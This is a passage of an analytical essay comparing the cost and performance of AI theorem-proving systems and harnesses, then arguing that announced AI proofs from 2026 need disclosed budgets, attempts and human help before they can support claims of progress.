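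Assumpção and colleagues report a clearer win for their own design, CodeEvolve. They compared it with ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, using the same model and budget, and CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. Tests with parts of CodeEvolve removed showed that its best results depended on the parts working together. But the other two systems are also evolutionary. Since sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, beating ShinkaEvolve isn't enough to show that evolution is worth its complexity.

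### h1 and Goedel-Architect

For proofs in Lean, the most thorough comparison is Moalla and colleagues' study of h1. Its main result is that h1 proved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each, while Goedel-Architect proved 597 at $1.47. They present this as a comparison on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. That is true of h1, but their own results table lists the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro as well for Goedel-Architect's 597, and Ganguly and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro. That run made up to four attempts per problem and started from proofs in ordinary language. Other points on the two systems' budget curves give a cleaner comparison:

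| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one attempt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.6% | $0.44 |
| h1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.6% | $0.46 |
| h1 without summaries | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.6% | $0.78 |
| Goedel-Architect, four attempts | Several | 88.8% | $1.47 |
| h1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect, later run | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.5% | $5.80 |
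| h1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | $6.32 |

With the same model, both systems score 75.6%. The two-cent difference in cost is not meaningful, because Moalla and colleagues had to estimate how much of h1's input came from the cache, and Goedel-Architect's price list is unknown. h1 is cheaper at 88.8% and Goedel-Architect is slightly cheaper at 95.5%, but the models differ at both levels. The blueprint therefore seems neither to help nor to hurt much on these problems.

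The table also shows that a loop can be too simple. Without summaries between rounds, h1 needed $0.78 to reach 75.6%, about 1.8 times what Goedel-Architect needed. It stopped at 82.4%, at a cost of $1.96, while the version with summaries reached 89.0% for slightly more than half that amount. Someone who had tested only the version without summaries would have concluded that planning was worth its cost.

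Something similar may have happened when Goedel-Architect compared its design with a simple baseline, in which the same model used tools without a blueprint. The baseline solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample with 32 attempts per problem, while h1 solved 89.0% of the whole benchmark with one long attempt per problem. The attempts aren't the same size, but much of the blueprint's apparent advantage probably came from a weak baseline.

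Moalla and colleagues found the same pattern on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. The developers of Numina-Lean-Agent, another elaborate system, switched to a special workflow of planners and provers for it, with a budget of $1,000 and a hint from GPT-5.2. h1 proved it with GPT-5.2 alone for $81.52. (Numina's figure is a limit rather than an amount spent, so the ratio between the two isn't a measure of efficiency.)

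### The interface to Lean

Although h1 doesn't plan proofs, its developers put a lot of work into how the model uses Lean. The model can search Lean's mathematical library, look up definitions and try out code fragments before editing the proof. The earlier loop AxProverBase gives the model one round of tool calls and then has it rewrite the whole proof. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 problems sampled from PutnamBench, and h1 solved 69.

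Both systems are simple loops with the same model and the same limit, so the 51 extra problems come from a better method. Part of the gain comes from avoiding trivial mistakes. In AxProverBase, 42.2% of failed compilations stopped because the model tried to import a library file that didn't exist. That can't happen in h1, which loads the whole library in advance. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's search and testing tools, its score fell from 69 to 49. Restoring the code-testing tool or any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss.

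They also tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. FATE-X is a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

| Harness | Solved in the PutnamBench sample | Solved in FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81 | 63 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 95 | 73 |
| h1 | 99 | 83 |

The first gain comes from the prompt and tools. The second comes partly from extra computation, which h1's better loop makes possible. It starts another round whenever the checker rejects a proof, whereas Claude Code can stop on its own.

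The number of problems solved also depends on how often the loop clears the conversation. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 50 problems in the PutnamBench sample when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized after ten turns and 60 when it summarized after 200. Summarizing after every turn discards context that the model could have reread cheaply from the cache. Rereading a very long conversation also costs little, but the model works less well in one.

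These results make "simple" a slightly misleading word for h1. It doesn't prescribe a proof strategy, but people designed its tools, prompts and summaries with care, as Moalla and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence favors working on those before working on a strategy.

### AlphaProof Nexus against its own basic agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared an elaborate system with a simple one that they had built. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent runs ten provers that share a population of unfinished proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. The basic agent runs provers that interact only with Lean and share nothing. Both use Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements and solved nine. The basic agent then attempted those nine and solved them all.

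For the main comparison, the full agent made ten runs at each problem. The basic agent made 100 single-prover attempts, which Tsoukalas and colleagues grouped into tens. This gives ten runs of ten provers for each design, with and without coordination. The success rates on six of the problems were:

| Erdős problem | Ten separate provers | Ten coordinated provers |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 80% |
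| 12(ii) | 100% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 10% |

Coordination helped a lot on problem 125 but hurt a lot on problem 152. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, and about half as cost-efficient on the other four. These costs exclude AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that including it didn't change the ranking beyond the margin of error.

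The reported average costs include only runs that found a proof, which hides much of the full agent's advantage on problem 125. Nine of the ten basic groups failed on that problem, compared with five of the ten full runs. If failures cost as much as successes, the basic agent's true cost per proof is about ten times its reported average, and the full agent's is about twice its reported average. The basic agent's figure is very rough because it comes from one successful group. Still, problem 125 is good evidence that coordination can be worth its cost on some problems.

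The test favors the full agent because it includes only the nine problems that agent had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344, but nobody ran it on them, so the comparison could not show it solving more than nine.

The model mattered more than the choice between the two designs. With the stronger model, the basic agent solved all nine problems without evolution or AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for 100 attempts per problem. Neither version solved any of the nine, even when the Flash version could call AlphaProof. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

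Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 on the same six problems, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of them, single h1 attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121, or $138 including failures. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent succeeded 76% of the time at $317, and groups of three basic attempts succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191. Both of these costs exclude failures.

On the sixth problem, number 125, Lean timed out in all 16 h1 attempts. Moalla and colleagues left it out of the average because the cost per success is undefined when there are no successes. That is a fair reason, but it removes the problem on which the elaborate system had its largest advantage over h1. With the problem included, the success rates are 69% for h1 and 72% for the full agent. h1 is still cheaper on most of these problems, but it no longer has the higher success rate.

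### The OEIS comparison

The largest reported gap between a simple system and an elaborate one comes from the 492 OEIS conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of them. In August 2026, Adamczewski reported that Claude Opus 4.8, in a plain loop with three tools, had resolved 147 "at a similar cost". Adamczewski sees this as support for the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's principle that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

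Both systems cost about $10 per resolved conjecture, but the AlphaProof Nexus figure is an estimate that its developers gave Adamczewski privately, and the plain loop's figure covers only its successes. If each of the 345 failures used its full $50 budget, the whole Opus run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture. No comparable total exists for AlphaProof Nexus, so its developers may have spent much more or much less on conjectures it failed to resolve.

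A difference in budget is nevertheless unlikely to explain the result. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points. The gap between 44 and 147 conjectures is 21 points, so at that rate AlphaProof Nexus would have needed over 100 times its budget to resolve 147. At the same rate, Opus with a limit of $5 would still have resolved about 20% of the conjectures, or nearly 100.

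The model is a more plausible explanation. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, while GPT-5.5 came out in April and Opus 4.8 in late May, and a gap of a few months can matter. On 100 research-level statements with known solutions, h1 needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than $9 to solve as many with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Separating the effect of the model from that of the method on the OEIS set would require running the plain loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nobody has published such a run.

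The two counts also have different standards. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted a proof only after people had confirmed that the Lean statement was correct and the conjecture was still open. Adamczewski used the statements as they were and expects that some are wrong, which usually makes them easier to resolve. This probably explains some of the extra 103, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

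A less prominent result in the same study is better evidence about design. Adamczewski tried a more complex agent on 100 randomly chosen conjectures, with a limit of $200 per conjecture. The agent could delegate work to subagents, store notes and keep a to-do list, but it did no better than the plain loop with the same models and spending limit. The complex agent wasn't designed for proofs, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a system like AlphaProof Nexus.

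### The case for elaborate search

Designers of elaborate systems can fairly say that critics are judging their choices by later models. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned their large run, simple loops were doing poorly on competition benchmarks and the full agent was doing well. They report that language models have changed substantially since then. They were surprised by how well the basic agent did, and they expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink. On this view, it was reasonable to build the full agent, though it became less necessary within months.

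Defenders of elaborate systems can also point to problems that simple loops don't solve. Besides Erdős problem 125, they can cite FormalQualBench, where MerLean, a system that breaks proofs into parts recursively, proved ten of the 23 theorems with Claude Opus 4.7. h1 proved nine with the same model. MerLean cost $118 per theorem proved, compared with $44 for h1. h1 proved 13 with the next version of Opus, but nobody tested MerLean with that version. Someone who needs a particular theorem proved is better off paying more if the cheaper system can't prove it.

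LEVER provides the best evidence so far that an elaborate system can beat a simple one at equal cost, because the comparison matched both the model and the budget. Jain and colleagues tested it against NEAR AI's agent, which works on a proof in one long conversation. Both systems used the same version of DeepSeek V4 Flash and could spend up to $3 on each of 80 fairly hard PutnamBench problems. LEVER solved 77 problems and NEAR AI's agent solved 64, and LEVER cost 34% less on average ($0.95 against $1.44).

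Two of the study's choices favor LEVER. Jain and colleagues picked problems that had cost a lot to run the NEAR AI agent on earlier, so the sample probably contains some that are hard for that agent in particular. They also priced both systems as if 90% of input came from the cache. The actual averages were 93.7% for the NEAR AI agent and 86.2% for LEVER, which starts many short conversations. At those rates, input would cost about 28% less for the NEAR AI agent and 29% more for LEVER. The cost gap would narrow, but these choices are unlikely to explain LEVER's lead of 13 problems.

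The gain may still not require a graph of plans. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to short conversations, which let LEVER read less than half as much input. h1 also keeps its conversations short by summarizing them, and it did better with a summary every ten turns than every 200. Comparing LEVER and h1 on the same model would show how much the planning itself adds. LEVER can also search for a particular kind of proof, such as a short one or one that stays within the subject of the theorem, which a plain loop isn't built to do.

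All these tests use problems that fit in one file. Moalla and colleagues accept that larger projects need ways to manage many files and share results between agents. They cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. They would let the agents organize themselves instead of prescribing a hierarchy, but their experiments don't test this approach.

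The evidence is strongest on competition problems, where a simple, well-built loop does about as well as planned or evolutionary search with the same model, and often costs less. On the hardest problems, the results are mixed and come from only a handful of theorems.

### What makes Eureka so cheap

In November 2026 Ganguly and colleagues reported that EUREKA had proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems for $0.17 each, including failed attempts. Among the other systems that solved at least 99%, NEAR AI's agent had the same reported cost, and the rest had reported costs between $3.52 and $74 per problem.

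EUREKA is close to a plain loop. One agent works with Lean and may start up to eight helpers. If it fails, a new conversation begins from the saved file and notes. The first run proved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts raised this to 99.7%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that a restart may help because the model can plan again from the partial proof with a shorter context, but they didn't test this directly.

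Method accounts for very little of the difference from h1 with GPT-5.5, which also proved 670 problems, at $9.17 each. That is 55 times EUREKA's cost, but the prices per token differ by about as much:

| Type of token | GPT-5.5, per million | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $5.00 | $0.15 | 33 |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.003 | 167 |
| Output | $30.00 | $0.60 | 50 |

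Ganguly and colleagues report how EUREKA's tokens divide among these types for solved problems across all their benchmarks. If the mix on PutnamBench is similar, the same tokens at GPT-5.5's prices would cost about $12 per problem, somewhat more than h1 spent. EUREKA is therefore cheaper because a model with very cheap tokens can now solve nearly all of these problems, not because its search needs less text.

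On DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, h1 solved fewer problems than EUREKA at over six times the cost per problem, with 598 solved at $1.08 each. Token prices can't explain the gap, because Moalla and colleagues used a lower output price, $0.28 per million tokens. The difference must come from EUREKA's newer version of the model, its harness or both, and separating the two effects would require running both harnesses on the same version.

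The tie with NEAR AI depends on the date of the prices used, although prices don't affect how either system searches. NEAR AI's $0.17 uses DeepSeek's earlier prices. At the prices Ganguly and colleagues used, the same work would cost $0.49. EUREKA's figure would rise to $0.45 if cached input cost ten times as much, because 97% of its tokens are cached input that it rereads.

Some of the price difference between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 may come from technical progress, since DeepSeek's model may need fewer operations per token. Outsiders can't tell how much, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.5's size.

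## What announced AI proofs show when their cost is unknown

The harness comparisons were possible because researchers had logged what the attempts cost. The most famous AI results of 2026 are proofs of single theorems, and outsiders know little about the effort behind many of them. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, names four gaps in such evidence. Developers announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used. Outsiders often can't tell how much people guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

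Tao had already complained about this in April, when he described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth gap, which is that developers rarely run different models on the same open problems. As a result, nobody knows when a model first became able to solve a given problem, or whether a competitor's model could solve it too.

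In the lecture, Tao writes the disputed claim as a template that is useful for reading announcements: some AI tools can do some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. The announcement of a proof gives the task and usually the model, but it often leaves out the expense, the supervision and the success rate. A reader who assumes favorable values for these ends up with a much stronger claim than the developer made.

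Some tests provide better-controlled evidence. Tao points to the second batch of First Proof, in which four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems. Expert referees passed at least one solution for each of seven problems, and the computation cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. FrontierMath Erdős, which has a $300 limit, is another example, but neither test covers the year's biggest theorems.

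### What is known about the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper. The proof is correct. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors. It is still unclear how much the proof shows about the methods that produced it.

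Alpöge disclosed the most about human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his note. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two arguments that already worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then contributed more and more, and by the end it "far outpaced" him. He singles out Claude's choice of how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts. He also writes that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026).

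According to the note, the argument descends from a method that Stepanov used for a related problem. The note's timeline covers six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" on October 6 to November 16. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a Quanta account that instead describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. A total for the effort would therefore depend on when one starts counting.

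Alpöge did not say how much computation was used. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) objected to this on the day of the announcement. The blogger had spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage for a smaller problem, and guessed that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation. That would put the cost at $1.3 million or more, but the figure rests on a guess, and a subscription can buy tokens worth several times its price at list rates.

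The proof's length isn't a reliable guide to its cost either. If a line of Lean averages 12 tokens, writing 17 million lines takes about 200 million tokens, which would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million. But a shortened version that appeared on November 25 has only 76,000 lines, which would cost about $46 to write. Neither figure includes the cost of searching for the argument. Alpöge has said that most of the original is probably unnecessary (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also admitted that he was joking when he said his prose draft was 250,000 pages long, and that it has about 60,000.

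### Other results of 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reporting that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. This fills in Tao's blank for supervision, at least for the central step. The Lean proof doesn't show the cost or the number of attempts, because Lean accepts a correct proof regardless of how many attempts came before it.

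Anthropic was more specific about cost in July, when it announced a result on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, with one researcher working alongside the model. That is about $1,700 an hour. A single copy writing 100 tokens per second produces only 360,000 tokens in an hour, so many copies were probably working in parallel. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work with the instruction not to look for "low hanging fruit", which is milder guidance than choosing the line of attack.

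A dollar figure can still be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that, for its ten August results, the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. Willison read this as the limit for each problem, but it could also be the total for all ten, an average of $200 each. The estimate uses GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although an early version of Astra produced the results. When Adamczewski and Bloom corrected their own costs from Sol's prices to Astra's, the amounts rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0. The same correction would raise $2,000 to between $3,600 and $4,000.

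OpenAI's $2,000 figure also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reproduces a post in which Noam Brown acknowledged that the team had tried other major problems without success. Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could use much more computation. An expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared citing the $2,000 to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket.

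For two other efforts, the developers published token counts that include some of the failed work. In August, Anthropic asked a research model to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie where all of them would lie if the hypothesis is true. The previous proven minimum was 41.6%. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended byproduct. The model wrote 31 million tokens and went through 650 unsuccessful ideas, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

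In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It reported how many output tokens its agents used on that problem and on everything they had attempted. The last column below shows the price of the output at $50 per million tokens, the rate Willison used for the total. This price excludes input tokens, and the companies' real costs may have been quite different.

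| Work | Output tokens | Cost of output at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis | 31 million | $1,550 |
| OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| All problems in OpenAI's September effort | 300 billion | $15 million |

The Navier–Stokes solution took about 4,200 times as many output tokens as Anthropic's August attempt. OpenAI's agents produced the tokens for the solution in 88 hours, while a single agent writing 100 tokens per second would have needed 41 years. A reader could not guess the size of the difference in token use from the two theorems alone.

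### What one proof can support

A correct proof shows that a theorem can be proved at some cost, but it may still be unclear who could prove it. The Riemann proof shows what Claude can do with an expert in number theory who has a promising idea. To support the claim that Claude could do this alone, Anthropic would need to run the model without Alpöge's idea, or at least publish the conversations so that others could see who contributed what.

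The claim about the model alone is stronger for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have copied the algorithm from that release. Success at two companies also makes a fluke unlikely. But companies sometimes learn from each other which problems are worth attempting, and token counts don't include the value of knowing that someone else is close to a solution. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumor that it later connected to Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a rival proof.

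Whether a result is cheap depends partly on the cost of failed attempts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many there were in August. The total for its September effort is public. If Navier–Stokes was the only problem it solved, the output cost per solved problem was $15 million rather than $6.5 million. To use the HAWK figure of $100,000 as a price for the next result of that kind, one would also need to know how many other targets the model worked on and what those attempts cost.

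A claim that methods improved needs a run of the old system on the same problem with the new system's budget. The two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis look at first like such a comparison, because a Claude model failed in August and another succeeded in November. But several things had changed by then:

- The model may have been better.
- The budget was probably much larger.
- An expert was steering the work.
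- OpenAI had published the result with which Alpöge's timeline begins.

Any of these might have made the difference, and so might a combination.

Acceleration is harder still to establish. Two measurements at matched cost can show that systems improved, but it takes at least three to show that they are improving faster than before. Counts of announced results are a poor substitute for these measurements. OpenAI went from ten results in August to results on 372 open problems in October, 37 times as many. In October it had tried about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. If it had tried 108 in August, the success rate would have been the same in both months, and the whole increase would have come from trying more problems. The count also varies. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists 722 papers on those 372 problems, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most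 famous problem*, mentions 706 significant results.

Failed forecasts are also weak evidence of acceleration. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven famous Millennium problems, might come in 2050, and expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These forecasts were clearly too pessimistic, but forecasters can underestimate a steady pace or fail to foresee that a company will spend millions of dollars on one theorem.

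### From mathematics to AI research

Some people have drawn conclusions about AI in general from the year's results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

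In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams, who is less sure, says that solving such a problem resembles the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, but that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

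The missing cost data matter because checking an idea is much cheaper in mathematics than in AI research. Suppose an idea costs $1 to generate and one in a hundred works. A success then costs about $100 if Lean does the checking, but $100,100 if testing each idea means training a model for $1,000. A system that succeeds in mathematics by trying enormous numbers of ideas would therefore be very expensive to use in AI research. But if a better model raised the share of good ideas from 1% to 10%, the cost of a success would fall tenfold in both fields. How well success in mathematics transfers to AI research depends on which of these happened, and a list of solved problems doesn't show which.

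Even if much of the progress came from larger budgets, Patel's forecast could still be right as long as budgets keep growing. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold to date could run. The estimate grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. On a benchmark where each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points, multiplying the budget for every problem by 4.6 would add 6.6 points.

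A company can increase the budget for one famous problem much faster than computing capacity grows, by moving chips to it. The $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes is about 22,000 times the $300 that each conjecture got in FrontierMath Erdős. Capacity growing 4.6 times a year would take about six and a half years to increase by that factor. So the most impressive proofs may show what AI can do with a budget that won't be available for ordinary problems for years. AI research involves many ordinary problems, although a developer might well decide to spend millions of dollars on some of them too.

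### Does METR's estimate separate research from compute?

The evaluator METR has better evidence of acceleration in AI development than any single proof, because it compares the pace in two periods. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data and judges that most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research.

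Crediting AI help for faster progress doesn't settle whether the research got better or just had more compute, since AI help itself takes compute. If a company gave its research agents 4.6 times as much compute, and the pace of progress rose with the square root of compute, the pace would go up by a factor of 2.1 with no improvement in how the agents do research. The square root is an invented assumption, and the 4.6 is Epoch AI's figure for all AI chips rather than Anthropic's chips specifically. In this example, METR would be right to credit AI help, even though the faster pace came entirely from more chips.

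To separate the two, we would have to compare the pace of improvement with and without AI help. Both periods would need the same total research compute, counting training runs, experiments and the agents, and the same inference budget for the models being tested. Outsiders can't fully check how far METR's data allowed this comparison, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

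### The reply that no budget could have bought it

Defenders of the 2026 results can reply that the exact cost hardly matters for the biggest theorems. If no amount of money could have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2025, then something other than the budget must have improved. The same reasoning applied to the old mixed-integer solvers, which solved only 14 more problems when given twelve times as long.

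A proof that exists can't literally be out of reach "at any price", because a program that tries every possible sequence of tokens will eventually write it down. But with 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of just 1,000 tokens, so the relevant limit is what a company could afford.

With that limit, the reply seems right about the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 GPT-5 failed in all 1,000 extra attempts at ten FrontierMath problems whose answers were already known. The same model very probably couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis with any sum OpenAI could have raised. But the reply only rules out the budget as the whole explanation for the improvement, which could have come from a better training method, a larger training run, or mathematics that people and other AI systems published in the meantime. The reply also doesn't show how fast the improvement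 happened.

The case for better models is clearer for some less famous results because they were cheap. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271, while four other models each failed with $300, so a larger budget can't explain its success. The other models made only one attempt each in that test and might have solved the problem with more, but Astra's six out of six makes luck an unlikely explanation for its own success.

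Anthropic could run a similar comparison for the Riemann hypothesis. The model that failed in August finished its training before the proof existed, so it can't have memorized the proof. Anthropic could give that model the November budget, the October papers and a record of Alpöge's suggestions. If it failed again, that would be good evidence that the success depended on the newer model. If it succeeded, the budget, the new papers and Alpöge's suggestions would explain most of the improvement since August.

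## What a comparable report has to state

Anthropic can rerun its own models on the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders have to work from what the company publishes. To compare one published result fairly with another, they need ten pieces of information.

| What to state | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Model version, effort setting and training cutoff | Versions with the same name can differ, and a model may have memorized any solution that appeared before its cutoff |
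| Harness, including prompts and tools | The same model can solve many more problems in a better harness |
| Unit and size of the budget | A score is one point on a budget curve, and the budget fixes its position |
| Tokens by type | Anyone can then recalculate the cost at other prices |
| Prices and their date | List prices can change within months |
| Hardware and clock time | Together they give chip-hours and show how much of the work ran in parallel |
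| Number of attempts, and what counts as one | One attempt and the best of 32 look the same in a list of scores |
| All problems tried | A success rate or a cost per solved problem has to include the failures |
| Feedback during the attempt | A system that learns its answer is wrong can try another |
| Human help | A good hint can replace a great deal of search |

The harness entry has to include the exact prompt, because a few words can change a score. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a test of xAI's Grok 4 on the 2025 IMO by MathArena, a public testing platform built mainly at ETH Zurich. The model scored 12% at first, and most of its answers had no explanation. It scored 21% with a short prompt that xAI had used in training.

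The same test shows why a report has to define "attempt". For each solution that reached the human graders, the model wrote 32 versions and then judged them two at a time in a knockout tournament. A tournament of 32 takes 31 comparisons, so each submitted solution required at least 63 calls to the model.

Listing every problem tried is easiest when the list exists beforehand. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as a reason for curating a set of open problems. Single results prove that AI can make important contributions, but judging how common those contributions are requires a "denominator", the number of problems tried.

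The third batch of First Proof shows how readers can use published costs. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil, a harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten problems correctly for $1,888, while Astra by itself answered seven for $36. Both had 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil therefore cost 52 times as much for two more correct answers. Finding out whether the harness or the extra spending made the difference would require spending about $1,888 on Astra alone, perhaps on 50 separate runs with a fixed rule for choosing among the answers.

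ProofCouncil had answered seven problems in the second batch for $3,200. It did better in the third batch for about 40% less, so higher spending can't explain the improvement, though the two batches had different problems.

### Results as a function of budget

Researchers were asking for this kind of reporting before current language models existed. Much of the unreported effort then went into tuning, which meant training a model many times with different settings and publishing the best result. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead publishing a curve that shows the expected best result after each number of trials. In one of the paper's tests, classifying the sentiment of sentences, a simple statistical model was the better choice with fewer than ten trials, while a neural network was better with more.

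They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference against a list of things to report. None covered the whole list. Only 14% gave the running time, and only 10% gave the number of trials.

Dodge and colleagues' rule for unequal budgets applies directly to provers. A comparison is conclusive only if the system with the smaller budget wins. They add that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, because people have years of experience with popular models and already know which settings are worth trying.

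*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the 2019 method of estimating such a curve from a few runs is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low, and derived an unbiased estimator. When each trial either succeeds or fails, the 2019 method amounts to putting the observed success rate into the pass@k formula. For GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture, that gives a pass@2 of 1 − (2/3)² = 56%, compared with 67% from counting the pairs of attempts that include a success.

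But an unbiased estimate can vary more from sample to sample. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. If a developer publishes the outcome of every attempt, readers can use whichever estimator they prefer.

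### What testers report now

| Benchmark | Cost figure | Spending covered | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | Expected dollars per problem, partly estimated | One figure per model in the main results | Each model's recommended one |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Dollars per task at retail prices | Several reasoning levels, up to $10,000 per run | Two, reported separately |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Dollars and hours for each solution | One limit of $300 and 72 hours | The same for every model |
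| First Proof | Total dollars per system | One run of up to 24 hours | Each system's own |

MathArena has published costs beside scores since its early days. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran each model four times on 130 problems from four contests. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% at $4.83 per contest, and Grok 4 Fast 90.6% at $0.18. Four runs on 130 problems are too few to tell these scores apart, so the 27-fold difference in cost is the more useful result.

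The current version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 80.6% for $1.07 per problem and Gemini 4 Argon at 62.1% for $11.49. The cheaper model scores higher, so its lead doesn't come from spending more. However, Dekoninck and colleagues can't afford to run every model on every benchmark, so they fill gaps in both the scores and the costs with statistical estimates. For a close comparison, the results on individual benchmarks are safer.

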